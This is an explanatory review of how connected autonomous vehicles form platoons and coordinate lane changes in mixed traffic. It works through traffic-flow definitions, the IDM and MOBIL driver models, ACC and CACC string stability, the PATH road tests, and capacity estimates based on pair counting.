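# Cooperative driving in mixed traffic: how autonomous vehicles form platoons and lane-change coalitions, and how much throughput they gain

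## Mixed traffic, cooperation, and how a throughput gain is counted

In cooperative driving, road vehicles exchange messages and adjust their speed, spacing and lane to one another's movements and plans. These vehicles are connected autonomous vehicles (CAVs), which drive themselves and send and receive data by radio. Unless a road authority reserves lanes for them, CAVs share the road with human-driven cars, which is called mixed traffic. Penetration is the share of all vehicles on the road that are CAVs. Much of the research is about how many more vehicles a road can carry at a given penetration if the CAVs cooperate than if they don't.

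Mu, Zhang and Park (2026), in *Multi-agent DRL-based Lane-Change Decision Model for Cooperative Platooning in Mixed Traffic*, describe CAVs that send each other messages giving their position, speed and acceleration. The messages travel up to 300 metres, which they take to be typical of vehicle radio. The simulated CAVs' sensors reach only 40 metres behind and 80 metres ahead. Human-driven cars broadcast nothing, so a CAV must rely on its sensors to detect them. Messages can also carry intentions. In the experiments in *A Fleet of Miniature Cars for Experiments in Cooperative Driving* (Hyldmar, He and Prorok, 2019), a car about to change lanes announces the position it would take up. Nearby cars treat that position as if a vehicle were already there, and brake or speed up to open a gap.

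Cooperation takes three main forms. First, CAVs can follow one another in a platoon, a line in one lane with short gaps. Ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC) follows the vehicle ahead using only sensors. Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) also uses that vehicle's messages, which allows a shorter gap. Mu and colleagues, for example, set the gap at 1.5 seconds behind a human driver and 1.0 second behind another CAV. Second, CAVs can look for a platoon (sometimes called a convoy) to join and work out whether joining is worthwhile. Some researchers model this with cooperative game theory, where a characteristic function gives the value that each possible group can obtain and the Shapley value divides the gain among the members. Third, a CAV can make room for another vehicle's lane change, which usually delays it slightly.

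### Flow, density, headway and capacity

The most basic measurement of traffic is a roadside count. If $N$ vehicles pass an observer during a period $T_{\text{obs}}$, the flow is $q = N/T_{\text{obs}}$, usually expressed in vehicles per hour. *Traffic Flow Theory* (Maerivoet and De Moor, 2005) lists throughput as a synonym for flow, but the word is most useful when it means a flow that somebody has counted. Density is the number of vehicles on a stretch of road divided by the length of the stretch, and measuring it requires a view of the whole stretch, such as an aerial photograph.

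Each vehicle also has a time headway, the time between the passing of the vehicle ahead and its own passing. Over a long count the headways add up to the whole observation period, so flow is the inverse of the mean headway $\bar h$. Flow also equals density $k$ times mean speed $\bar v$. With the headway in seconds and flow in vehicles per hour:

$$q = \frac{3600}{\bar h}, \qquad q = k\,\bar v .$$

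If a lane has 25 vehicles per kilometre, all moving at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), its flow is 1,800 vehicles per hour. One vehicle passes every 2 seconds, and the distance from one rear bumper to the next is 40 metres.

Maerivoet and De Moor restrict the second relation to steady traffic made up of similar vehicles, or of groups that are each uniform, and the speed in it must be the average over the vehicles present on a stretch. A roadside detector that averages the speeds of passing cars gives a higher value, because faster cars are more likely to pass it in a given time. The excess is $\sigma^2/\bar v$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the speeds. It is often negligible in light traffic and reaches about 10% in congestion. *Constructing the fundamental diagrams of traffic flow from large-scale vehicle trajectory data* (2025) avoids the restriction to steady traffic by defining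 the quantities over a region of road and time. Flow is the total distance travelled in the region divided by its area (length times duration), and density is the total time spent there divided by the same area. Speed is defined as flow divided by density, so the relation always holds.

A smaller source of error is that many papers write "headway" for the time gap, which runs from the leader's rear bumper to the follower's front bumper and so leaves out the time a vehicle takes to travel its own length. A 5-metre car at 20 metres per second takes a quarter of a second to do that, which is an error of about an eighth at headways near 2 seconds.

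The Texas transport department's design guidance, *Highway Capacity*, defines capacity as the maximum hourly flow that one can reasonably expect on a uniform section of road under the prevailing conditions. Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, stress that capacity depends on driving style as well as on the number of lanes, which is why automated driving might change it. Capacity on real roads also tends to be lower than published values. *Defining, Measuring, and Modeling Capacity for the Highway Capacity Manual* (2016) cites field measurements at several freeway bottlenecks that were a few hundred vehicles per lane below the values in the standard American manual.

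### The simulated human driver

Few researchers can run experiments on a motorway, so most of the evidence comes from simulations. Simulations of mixed traffic have to model human drivers, and most studies do this with two formulas, one for accelerating and braking and the other for changing lanes.

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) covers acceleration. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. In its usual form it reads:

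$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is the speed at which that gap is closing. The factor $a$ outside the bracket is the maximum acceleration. The term $(v/v_0)^{\delta}$ reduces the acceleration to zero as the car approaches its desired speed $v_0$; the exponent $\delta$ is normally 4. The term $(s^*/s)^2$ produces braking and grows quickly once the actual gap falls below the desired gap $s^*$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the distance $vT$ covered in a fixed time gap $T$, and a part that matters only when the two cars' speeds differ. This last part keeps braking near a comfortable deceleration $b$ in ordinary situations and allows harder braking in emergencies.

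Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give typical settings for four kinds of driver:

| IDM parameter | Normal | Timid | Aggressive | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ (km/h) | 120 | 100 | 140 | 85 |
| Time gap $T$ (s) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Standstill distance $s_0$ (m) | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Maximum acceleration $a$ (m/s²) | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
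| Comfortable deceleration $b$ (m/s²) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

When everyone drives at the same constant speed, the formula settles at the gap

$$s_e = \frac{s_0 + vT}{\sqrt{1-(v/v_0)^4}} .$$

For a line of normal drivers at 20 metres per second this is about 34 metres. Adding a 5-metre car gives a headway of just under 2 seconds and a flow of about 1,830 vehicles per hour. Shorten $T$ to 1.0 second, change nothing else, and the flow at that speed becomes about 2,520. Kesting and colleagues accordingly call the time gap the most important parameter for the maximum flow. (Dividing 3,600 by the 1.5-second gap, as though it were the headway, would have given 2,400 for the normal drivers, far too high.)

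The denominator makes the IDM gap much larger than $s_0 + vT$ as traffic nears the drivers' desired speed, which is awkward for studies of CAVs. With the normal values of $T$ and $s_0$, a driver with a desired speed of 20 metres per second who follows at 19 settles about 71 metres behind the car ahead, while $s_0 + vT$ is 30.5 metres. Treiber and Kesting list this among the model's minor imperfections and offer a corrected formula, though they add that some real drivers do leave larger gaps in this way.

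Mu and colleagues use the uncorrected version for human drivers whose desired speeds centre on 20 metres per second, in traffic that averages 18.5 to 19.5. Their automated vehicles follow an $s_0 + vT$ rule and would keep about 33 metres behind a human driver at 19 metres per second, without any messages. The runs last only 80 seconds, so the gaps may never settle, and the size of the effect can't be calculated from the formula alone. Still, some of the capacity gained when CAVs replace IDM drivers near their desired speed probably comes from this quirk.

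Treiber and Kesting also note that IDM drivers brake too hard when a car cuts in and leaves a very small gap. A simulation built on the IDM may therefore exaggerate how much an abrupt lane change disrupts traffic, and so exaggerate the benefit of making room in advance.

For the lane changes themselves most studies use MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes". A driver $c$ who considers a change compares accelerations, as the IDM calculates them, before and after the move. Two other drivers count: the new follower $n$ in the target lane and the old follower $o$ in the present lane. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The safety condition is

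$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}},$$

so the change must not force the new follower to brake harder than a limit $b_{\text{safe}}$, which Kesting and colleagues put at about 4 m/s². The incentive condition is

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}} .$$

The first bracket is the driver's own gain in acceleration. The second is the combined gain or loss of the two followers, weighted by the politeness factor $p$. The driver ignores the followers when $p=0$ and gives their acceleration as much weight as the driver's own when $p=1$. The threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes with almost no benefit.

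In a hypothetical case, a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.6 m/s², lower the new follower's by 0.8 and raise the old follower's by 0.2, with a threshold of 0.2. An egoistic driver ($p=0$) changes lanes because 0.6 exceeds 0.2. At $p=0.5$ the weighted sum is 0.3, so the driver still changes lanes. At $p=1$ the sum is zero, so the driver stays in the current lane.

### What to compare with

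A percentage gain needs a starting point, and the literature offers at least four:

- Human drivers only. The gain then includes everything that CAVs bring: automated control, shorter gaps, and whatever coordination adds.
- Automated vehicles without messages. These use ACC and their own sensors, so the comparison takes out the effect of automation as such.
- Connected vehicles that do not coordinate. They follow closely when they happen to end up behind one another, but each picks its lane for its own benefit.
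- Vehicles that follow a simple cooperative rule, for instance "move towards the nearest CAV if the change is safe and worthwhile". What remains is the advantage of a more elaborate method over a cheap one.

The reported gain depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a lane carries 1,800 vehicles per hour with only human drivers, 1,900 when uncoordinated CAVs replace some of them, and 2,050 when those same CAVs coordinate. The gain is 250 vehicles per hour, or 14%, over human traffic, and 150, or 8%, over traffic with uncoordinated CAVs. Both calculations are correct, but only the second measures the gain from coordination alone. The first also includes the 100 vehicles per hour gained by replacing human drivers with uncoordinated CAVs.

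Mu and colleagues' results show the same pattern. At 50% penetration, the calculated capacity is 1,809 vehicles per hour per lane when the CAVs change lanes out of self-interest, using MOBIL. It is 1,884 when they follow a simple platoon-seeking rule and 1,909 when a trained controller chooses the lane changes. The controller's gain is 5.5% over self-interested lane changing and 1.3% over the simple rule. With self-interested lane changing throughout, raising penetration from 12.5% to 50% increases capacity from 1,440 to 1,809, or 26%. Most of the total rise from 1,440 to 1,909 therefore comes from having more CAVs on the road, and from the short gaps they keep when they meet by chance, rather than from cooperative lane changing.

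A fair comparison also keeps everything else the same. Mu and colleagues ran each method on the same 100 starting configurations with the same human drivers, so no method had an advantage from easier initial traffic.

A non-cooperative baseline that uses MOBIL with a positive politeness factor $p$ already gives some weight to the effects on other vehicles. Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-change models correspond to $p=0$. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which automated vehicles with large values of $p$ improved both efficiency and safety in mixed traffic. A baseline with a high $p$ may therefore already include part of the gain from cooperation.

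The settings vary a lot. Mu and colleagues give their baseline CAVs $p=0.1$, while their simulated humans have 0.3, 0.8 or 1.0 depending on temperament, so these CAVs are less considerate than the drivers they replace. They are also far more cautious, with a safe-braking limit of 0.8 m/s² against 2 to 5 for the humans, which rules out many lane changes. Hyldmar and colleagues call their baseline "egocentric", yet its politeness factor is 0.5 in the normal setting and, oddly, 1.0 in the aggressive one. Their cooperative cars differ from this baseline both in using messages and in having a looser braking limit, which lets them merge into tighter spaces. The gain reflects these differences together, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it comes from the messages.

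### Four results that need not agree

Studies of cooperative driving report platoon rate, mean speed, calculated capacity or counted throughput. These measures can change quite independently, so an increase in one does not imply an increase in the others.

Platoon rate is the share of CAVs travelling in a platoon. At 12.5% penetration, Mu and colleagues' trained controller raises it from 0.10 under MOBIL to 0.35, an improvement of 250%. Calculated capacity rises by only 1.2%, from 1,440 to 1,457, and mean speed stays at 18.5 metres per second. The capacity gain is small because only three of the 24 vehicles on the three-lane road are CAVs, so platooning can shorten at most two of the 21 gaps between vehicles. Platoon rate measures whether the grouping method works, but at low penetration even a very effective method may hardly change the traffic.

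Traffic can have a higher mean speed but a lower capacity. At 50% penetration, the self-interested CAVs produce the fastest traffic in the comparison (19.5 metres per second, against 19.4 for the trained controller) but the lowest capacity. Flow is speed times density, so a slightly slower lane carries more traffic if its vehicles are closer together.

In *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow*, Buckman, Karaman and Rus (2023) measured flow only by speed. They simulated 24 vehicles and varied the share of "prosocial" drivers, who give a neighbour's reward the same weight as their own. They then divided the average speed by that of the same traffic with only egoistic drivers. Overall, they found no statistically significant change. Because the study measured speed and its vehicles exchanged no explicit messages, it isn't evidence that communicating vehicles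 can't raise throughput.

Whether higher speed raises throughput depends on the road. A closed circuit with a fixed number of cars has constant density, so flow rises in proportion to average speed. On an open road below capacity, throughput equals the rate at which vehicles arrive, so cooperation can shorten everyone's journey without changing throughput. Throughput there can rise only when demand exceeds what the road would carry without cooperation.

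Mu and colleagues calculate capacity as $q = 3600\,\bar v/\bar s$, where $\bar v$ is the mean speed and $\bar s$ is the mean distance between successive vehicles (the gap plus a vehicle's length). This is the flow that would pass a point if an endless stream of vehicles kept the same speed and spacing. In the simulation, each lane holds only eight vehicles, none enters or leaves, and none reaches the end of the road within the 80 seconds. Keeping the population constant isolates the effect of the lane changes on platooning, but it excludes the events that limit flow on real roads. According to Treiber and Kesting, a jam on an open road needs high demand, a bottleneck and a disturbance, and a small closed group on a uniform road has neither the high demand nor the bottleneck. Treiber and colleagues put the typical capacity loss after traffic breaks down at around 20%. A calculated gain of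 5% is small by comparison, and whether the real effect is a gain or a loss could depend on whether the extra lane changes prevent breakdowns or trigger them.

Counted throughput is the measure closest to what a road operator cares about. Simulations count vehicles with a virtual detector, a line across the road that records each vehicle as it passes. Hyldmar and colleagues measured throughput with 16 physical miniature cars on a two-lane indoor track, where one car stopped after 20 seconds and blocked its lane. Average throughput rose from 0.245 to 0.330 cars per second, or 35%, when the cars cooperated. Every car in that comparison was automated, so the result is only weak evidence about mixed traffic.

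A short vehicle count can misstate the hourly flow. Maerivoet and De Moor give an example of a morning peak in which the four quarter-hours run at 3,500, 6,600, 6,200 and 4,500 vehicles per hour. The hourly flow is 5,200, but a count taken only during the busiest quarter-hour would be 27% higher. Hyldmar and colleagues' runs are shorter still, at 200 seconds. At the rates they report, roughly 49 cars pass a given point in that time without cooperation and 66 with it.

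Many studies also report travel time, which exaggerates the gain in capacity. Treiber and Kesting simulated vehicles whose cruise control adapts to the traffic situation, for example by closing up at bottlenecks. Each additional 1% of equipped vehicles raised capacity by about 0.3% but cut the longest travel times by about 4%. Travel times changed more because a queue grows with the difference between demand and capacity. If 1,900 vehicles per hour arrive at a bottleneck that passes 1,800, the queue gains 100 vehicles every hour, and a 3% increase in capacity cuts that growth by more than half.

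## Following at shorter gaps

CAVs can raise a lane's capacity by driving closer together. How closely they can follow depends on the control law that sets each vehicle's acceleration and on how the whole line of vehicles responds when the first one brakes.

### The target gap and the capacity it allows

The follower starts from a target gap, which most control laws calculate as

$$s_d = vT + s_0 .$$

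As in the IDM, $v$ is the follower's speed, $T$ is the time gap and $s_0$ is the standstill distance. The term $vT$ grows with speed, so the follower has the same time to react at any speed, while $s_0$ keeps the bumpers apart in a stationary queue. Mu and colleagues set $s_0$ to 4.2 metres for their automated vehicles, and $T$ to 1.5 seconds for ACC and 1.0 seconds for CACC.

If every vehicle has length $L$ and holds its target gap at the same speed, the lane carries

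$$q = \frac{3600\,v}{vT + s_0 + L}$$

vehicles per hour. Take 5-metre cars at 20 metres per second. With $T$ at 1.5 seconds each car takes up 30 + 4.2 + 5 = 39.2 metres of road, and the flow is about 1,840 vehicles per hour. With $T$ at 1.0 second each car takes up 29.2 metres, and the flow is about 2,470. That is 34% more, and it is a ceiling: a lane reaches it only if every vehicle follows another one that transmits.

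With the same settings, cutting the time gap by a third raises the flow by at most 26% at 10 metres per second and 38% at 30, compared with a lane full of automated vehicles that don't exchange messages. The gain would be 50% if cars had no length and stopped bumper to bumper. It is smaller because each car's length and standstill distance take up 9.2 metres regardless of the time gap, and this is a larger share of the spacing at low speed.

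### How ACC and CACC hold the gap

The calculation assumes that everyone drives at a constant speed. When speeds change, the follower has to correct its gap. Call the actual gap $s$ and the gap error $e = s - (vT + s_0)$, which is negative when the follower is too close. A standard ACC law commands the acceleration

$$u = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e ,$$

where $\dot e$ is the rate at which the error is changing. The first term closes or opens the gap. The second reacts to the trend, so that the car begins to brake while it is still closing in and eases off before it overshoots. Mu and colleagues use $k_p = 0.4$ and $k_d = 0.6$.

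Suppose an ACC car at a steady 20 metres per second is 32.2 metres behind a car driving 1 metre per second slower. Its target distance is 34.2 metres, so the error is −2 metres and changing at −1 metre per second. The commanded acceleration is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (−1), or −1.4 m/s², which is moderate braking.

This law always reacts late. At the moment the leader touches the brakes, neither the gap nor the speed difference has changed, so the command is still zero. CACC adds a third term that depends on the leader's acceleration $a_\ell$, which arrives by radio:

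$$u = k_p\,e + k_d\,\dot e + f(a_\ell) .$$

The follower can now begin to brake before the gap has shrunk. The function $f$ is a filter that smooths the transmitted acceleration, and the gap rule determines how much smoothing is right. To keep exactly the target gap while speeds change, the follower's acceleration $a$ must satisfy $v_\ell - v = T a$, where $v_\ell$ is the leader's speed. The follower's acceleration then approaches the leader's with time constant $T$. If the leader suddenly brakes at 2 m/s² and $T$ is 1.0 second, the follower should be braking at about 1.26 m/s² one second later. The two feedback terms still correct any remaining error.

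### Why braking can grow along a line of cars

A line of vehicles is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes back from each car to the next. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control in Real Traffic Situations* (Milanés, Shladover and colleagues, 2014) tests for this by dividing the amplitude of each car's oscillations by that of the car ahead. This ratio, called the gain, must not exceed 1 at any frequency.

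Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *Traffic Wave Properties for Automated Vehicles During Traffic Oscillations via Analytical Approximations* that each car in a line of identical cars multiplies the disturbance by the gain, so even small departures from 1 matter. Cars far enough back drive at an almost constant speed if the gain is below 1, but if it is above 1, the oscillation grows until cars alternate between a full stop and free driving.

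For the ACC law above, in an idealised car that carries out its commands instantly, the gain for an oscillation of angular frequency $\omega$ is

$$|G| = \sqrt{\frac{k_p^2 + k_d^2\omega^2}{\left(k_p - (1+k_dT)\,\omega^2\right)^2 + (k_d + k_pT)^2\omega^2}} .$$

Multiplying this out shows that the gain stays at or below 1 at every frequency only if $k_p T^2 \ge 2$. With $k_p = 0.4$, the time gap would have to be at least 2.24 seconds. At 1.5 seconds, the most amplified oscillation has a period of about 26 seconds and grows by 4% per car. At 1.0 second, its period is about 19 seconds and it grows by 12% per car, so it triples over ten cars.

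Add the transmitted acceleration, with the smoothing described above, and the same algebra collapses to

$$|G| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2T^2}} ,$$

which is below 1 at every frequency. The 19-second oscillation now shrinks by about 5% per car at the 1.0-second setting. This is the technical case for CACC: the message makes the short gap usable.

Mu and colleagues say they tuned their controller gains to preserve string stability, but their ACC mode at 1.5 seconds narrowly fails the test for it. This matters little in their traffic because a CAV uses ACC only behind a human driver, so long strings of ACC cars never form.

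A stiffer controller, with a higher $k_p$, would pass the test at a shorter gap. However, Milanés and Shladover (2014) warn in *Modeling cooperative and autonomous adaptive cruise control dynamic responses using experimental data* that gains chosen for string stability can make the car less pleasant to ride in when it follows just one other vehicle. The idealised calculation also leaves out the time a real car's sensor takes to process distance measurements and the time its engine and brakes take to respond.

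### Road tests with production cars

The California PATH programme, a transport research group at the University of California, Berkeley, measured the difference on public highways. Milanés and colleagues used four Infiniti M56 saloons with factory-fitted ACC, which measures the distance to the car ahead by laser. They added radios and their own CACC controller. Drivers could set the factory ACC to gaps of 1.1, 1.6 or 2.2 seconds and the CACC to gaps of 0.6, 0.9 or 1.1 seconds.

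The CACC controller was more elaborate than the law above. The standard law uses the acceleration of the car ahead, but here each follower received that car's speed command and also corrected its own distance from the first car in the line. The controller's commands went through the factory throttle and brake system, which the researchers could not alter.

In the main test, the first of the four cars automatically sped up from 25.5 to 29.5 metres per second and slowed down again four times, at rates that rose from $g/80$ to $g/10$ (about 1 m/s²). The other three cars followed, once using ACC with a 1.1-second gap and once using CACC with a 0.6-second gap, the shortest setting of each system.

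With ACC, the disturbance grew from car to car. When the first car braked at 0.1 $g$, the fourth braked at 0.3 $g$, an average increase of 44% per car. The fourth car responded so late that it was still accelerating while the first was braking. With CACC, the fourth car braked more gently than the first, although the gaps were little more than half as long. The radios lost almost no messages, so this was a test of CACC in good conditions.

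Milanés and colleagues point out that the factory ACC was a well-regarded product, that its designers had taken string stability seriously, and that it was more stable than some of its competitors. But they did not test the same controller with and without the messages, so some of the difference may come from the CACC controller's better design rather than the messages.

Milanés and Shladover then fitted simple formulas to the recordings. Their ACC formula has gains of 0.23 on the gap error and 0.07 on the speed difference. At a 1.1-second setting, these gains imply that an oscillation with a period of 15 seconds grows by about 59% per car. In a simulated line of five ACC cars, the leader slowed from 30 to 26 metres per second and the last car slowed to 20. They calculated that a tenth car would stop completely if its driver left the system on. A simulated line of ten CACC cars followed the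 same leader without amplifying its speed changes. Seven CACC cars placed behind two ACC cars greatly reduced the oscillation those two had created.

They also installed the IDM, which many traffic simulations use to represent ACC, as a controller in one of the cars. With the time gap set to 1.1 seconds, the car should have followed at 28 to 32 metres, but the distance varied between 38 and 53. Most of the extra distance arose because the IDM leaves a long gap near the desired speed. With the test settings, its formula gives about 52 metres at 29.5 metres per second. The car also responded to the leader more slowly than the factory ACC did. Earlier simulations with the IDM had found stable strings of ACC vehicles. Milanés and Shladover attribute the disagreement with their road test to sensing and actuation delays that the simulations omitted.

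Four identical cars are a small sample, but a later test of other models produced a similar result. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* covers seven 2018-model cars from two makes, using data from more than 1,200 miles of car-following. The researchers fitted a mathematical model to each car's behaviour and found that all seven were string unstable.

### The gaps that drivers chose

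Shorter gap settings add capacity only if drivers use them. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control*, Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2011) let 16 members of the public, eight men and eight women, try ACC and CACC in an earlier pair of PATH test cars on their daily commutes. The ACC had gap settings of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.2 seconds. The CACC had settings of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1 seconds and always started at 1.1, so drivers had to select any shorter gap themselves.

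While following another car with CACC, the drivers spent 57% of the time at the 0.6-second gap setting and 24% at 0.7 seconds. With ACC, they spent about half the time at 1.1 seconds and nearly a third at 2.2 seconds. Weighted by these shares, the average setting was about 0.7 seconds with CACC and 1.5 seconds with ACC.

The averages combine very different choices by men and women. The men used the 0.6-second setting for over 81% of their time with the system, and the women for about 28%. The women most often chose 0.7 seconds, and they spent more than a fifth of the time at 1.1 seconds. A capacity forecast based on the average therefore depends on the mix of men and women driving.

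The gap settings for the two systems overlapped only at 1.1 seconds. Drivers could not choose a long gap with CACC or a very short one with ACC, which must explain part of the difference in their choices. On the CACC trips, a researcher also rode in the car and a member of the project drove the vehicle ahead. Both may have made short gaps feel safer than they would in everyday driving. Several of the first drivers found the ride jerky at the shortest settings. The researchers softened the controller's response for the second half of the group, but this had no significant effect on the gaps people chose.

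### Lane capacity in simulation

These choices were the input to a simulation usually cited as Shladover, Su and Lu (2012). The detailed tables are in a report for the California transport department, *Development and Evaluation of Selected Mobility Applications for VII* (Shladover, Lu and colleagues, 2011). The simulated road was a single straight lane, 6.5 kilometres long, with a speed limit of 120 km/h. A detector at 6 kilometres counted vehicles for an hour. Each ACC or CACC car received a gap setting at random, in the proportions the test drivers had used.

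When the lane had only ACC cars and human drivers, it carried between 2,031 and 2,101 vehicles per hour at every share of ACC, because the two were set to follow at nearly the same headway. The ACC cars had a headway of 1.68 seconds, made up of an average gap of 1.53 seconds plus the 0.14 seconds that a 4.7-metre car takes to travel its own length at 120 km/h. The simulated human drivers had a desired headway of 1.64 seconds, chosen to match a typical capacity of 2,200 vehicles per hour.

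With CACC in every car the lane carried about 4,000 vehicles per hour. Intermediate shares brought much less, because a CACC car had to fall back on ACC behind a vehicle that did not transmit. Shladover and colleagues also tried fitting the human-driven cars with a simple radio that broadcasts position and speed, so that CACC cars could follow them closely too:

| Share of CACC cars | Capacity with 10% ACC cars and the rest human-driven (vehicles per hour) | Capacity with all other cars human-driven and transmitting (vehicles per hour) |
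|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,065 | 2,123 |
| 30% | 2,170 | 2,395 |
| 50% | 2,389 | 2,685 |
| 70% | 2,662 | 3,041 |
| 90% | 3,389 | 3,624 |

The capacities at a 10% share are below the 2,200 assumed for human drivers. The PATH researchers had earlier assumed that everyone would accept a CACC gap of 0.5 seconds, and predicted about 3,500 vehicles per hour for a mixture of 80% CACC and 20% ACC. With the gaps that drivers actually chose, the prediction fell to about 3,000.

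The full-cooperation figure of 4,000 is consistent with the much lower 2,470 calculated at the start of this section, because the two rest on different assumptions. Shortening the gap setting in the formula from 1.0 second to the drivers' average of 0.7 raises the result from 2,470 to about 3,090. Also raising the speed from 72 to 120 km/h brings it to 3,670. Then using 4.7-metre cars and leaving out the standstill distance, which the simulation's gap rule does not include, brings it to about 4,250. Small disturbances in the simulated traffic probably account for the remaining difference.

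The simulation's ACC and CACC cars followed the same simplified law, in which acceleration equals the speed difference plus a quarter of the gap error, and differed only in their time gaps. Under the gain test for an idealised car, this law damps oscillations at all three ACC settings and amplifies them by about 3% per car at a time gap of 0.6 seconds. In the later road tests, however, it was the ACC cars that amplified oscillations, so the simulated capacity for a lane full of ACC cars is probably too high. Milanés and Shladover concluded from their own tests that large numbers of ACC cars could reduce highway capacity.

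Recent simulations keep the same basic control laws but use longer gaps. Mu, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Formation and Investigation of Cooperative Platooning at the Early Stage*, set the time gap to 1.2 seconds for every type of controller, so any benefit from messages had to come from smoother driving rather than closer following. They also tested an extension for a CAV that is behind an unconnected human driver when the car ahead of that driver transmits. The CAV uses the transmitting car's acceleration to predict what the human driver will do. Compared with CAVs that had only ACC and CACC, those with the extension spent up to 24% more time in platoons, with 11% less acceleration and 7% lower fuel consumption. Messages can thus improve comfort and fuel use without shortening gaps, but these are not gains in capacity.

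Both this study and the 2026 one by Mu and colleagues rely on earlier control research for the finding that ACC amplifies braking at short gaps and that the transmitted acceleration counters this. Neither includes new road tests. The share of CAVs reaches at most 40% in the 2025 study and 50% in the 2026 one, so they neither confirm nor refute the estimate of 4,000 vehicles per hour for a lane with only CAVs, but their settings imply a lower figure. If every car in the PATH simulation kept a 1.0-second gap, the lane could carry at most about 3,160 vehicles per hour.

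## How the share and grouping of connected vehicles limit the gain

A human-driven car between two CAVs breaks the chain of messages they need to keep a short gap, as *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) points out. The capacity of a lane therefore depends on both how many CAVs use it and the order of the vehicles.

### Counting the pairs

If a fraction $p$ of the vehicles are CAVs and the order is random, the probability that a vehicle and the one ahead of it are both CAVs is $p^2$, so a fraction $p^2$ of all vehicles can follow at the short gap. That is one vehicle in 64 at 12.5% penetration and one in four at 50%.

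The mean headway is a sum over the four possible pairs. Write $h_{HC}$ for the headway of a human driver behind a CAV, $h_{CH}$ for a CAV behind a human driver, and so on, with the follower first:

$$\bar h = (1-p)^2 h_{HH} + p(1-p)\,(h_{HC}+h_{CH}) + p^2 h_{CC} .$$

*Freeway Lane Management Approach in Mixed Traffic Environment with Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) calculates lane capacity from a sum of this kind. It treats a long stretch of traffic as a ring, so every vehicle has another ahead of it and there are as many pairs as vehicles.

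The 5-metre cars of the previous section, at 20 metres per second, took up 39.2 metres of road each at a 1.5-second time gap and 29.2 metres at 1.0 second. If only a CAV behind a CAV uses the shorter spacing, the mean spacing is $39.2 - 10p^2$ metres and the lane carries

$$q = \frac{72{,}000}{39.2 - 10p^2}$$

vehicles per hour. With no CAVs that is about 1,840, at 50% penetration about 1,960, and at 100% about 2,470. The first half of the changeover adds 7% and the second half 26%.

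The same rule also fits the PATH simulation by Shladover and colleagues well. The calculation converts capacities of 2,060 vehicles per hour for a lane without CACC and 4,000 for an all-CACC lane to headways, then weights them by $1-p^2$ and $p^2$. The results are within 2% of the simulated capacities at all five CACC shares from 10% to 90% when the human-driven cars had no radios. Because the simulation modelled individual vehicles speeding up and slowing down, this agreement suggests that pair counting captures most of what happens in a single lane.

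Some capacity models assume that autonomous vehicles can follow any vehicle closely, not just another autonomous one. *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018) presents models with and without this assumption. With it, the order of vehicles makes no difference and the mean spacing is $39.2 - 10p$. At 50% penetration, this gives about 2,105 vehicles per hour instead of 1,960. If autonomous vehicles can only follow each other closely, a forecast that uses $p$ instead of $p^2$ overestimates capacity by the largest percentage at about 54% penetration.

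### The most that grouping can add

If the CAVs sort themselves into one long line, every CAV except the leader follows another CAV, so the share of short gaps rises from $p^2$ to almost $p$. The mean spacing falls to about $39.2 - 10p$, the same as if CAVs could follow human drivers closely.

| Penetration | Random order (vehicles per hour) | Perfect grouping (vehicles per hour) | Gain from grouping |
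|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1,844 | 1,897 | 2.9% |
| 25% | 1,867 | 1,962 | 5.1% |
| 50% | 1,962 | 2,105 | 7.3% |
| 75% | 2,144 | 2,271 | 5.9% |
| 90% | 2,315 | 2,384 | 3.0% |

Grouping can help only the CAVs that would follow a human driver in a random order, which make up a share $p(1-p)$ of all vehicles at CAV penetration $p$. This share is small when CAVs are rare, and also when they are common, because most then already follow another CAV by chance. With these spacings, the gain from grouping is at most about 7.3% at any penetration.

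The gain from grouping also depends on the baseline. If human drivers and CAVs alternated at 50% penetration, no CAV would follow another and the lane would carry 1,837 vehicles per hour. Perfect grouping would raise that by 15%, but half of the gain would come from undoing an unusually bad order.

Mu and colleagues' trained lane-change controller gained 5.5% at 50% penetration and 1.2% at 12.5%, both below these ceilings. Their simulated traffic differs from the example, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a better controller could increase the gain only to a limited extent.

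For simplicity, the ceiling assumes that everyone drives at the same steady speed, human drivers keep 39.2 metres behind any vehicle, messages always arrive, platoons can grow without limit, and CAVs reach their places without disturbing anyone. The gap between CAVs matters most. At the 0.6-second setting that drivers in the PATH trial used most, a CAV behind another CAV would take up 21.2 metres, and perfect grouping at 50% penetration would add 15%. The 7% ceiling therefore applies only to a 1.0-second gap.

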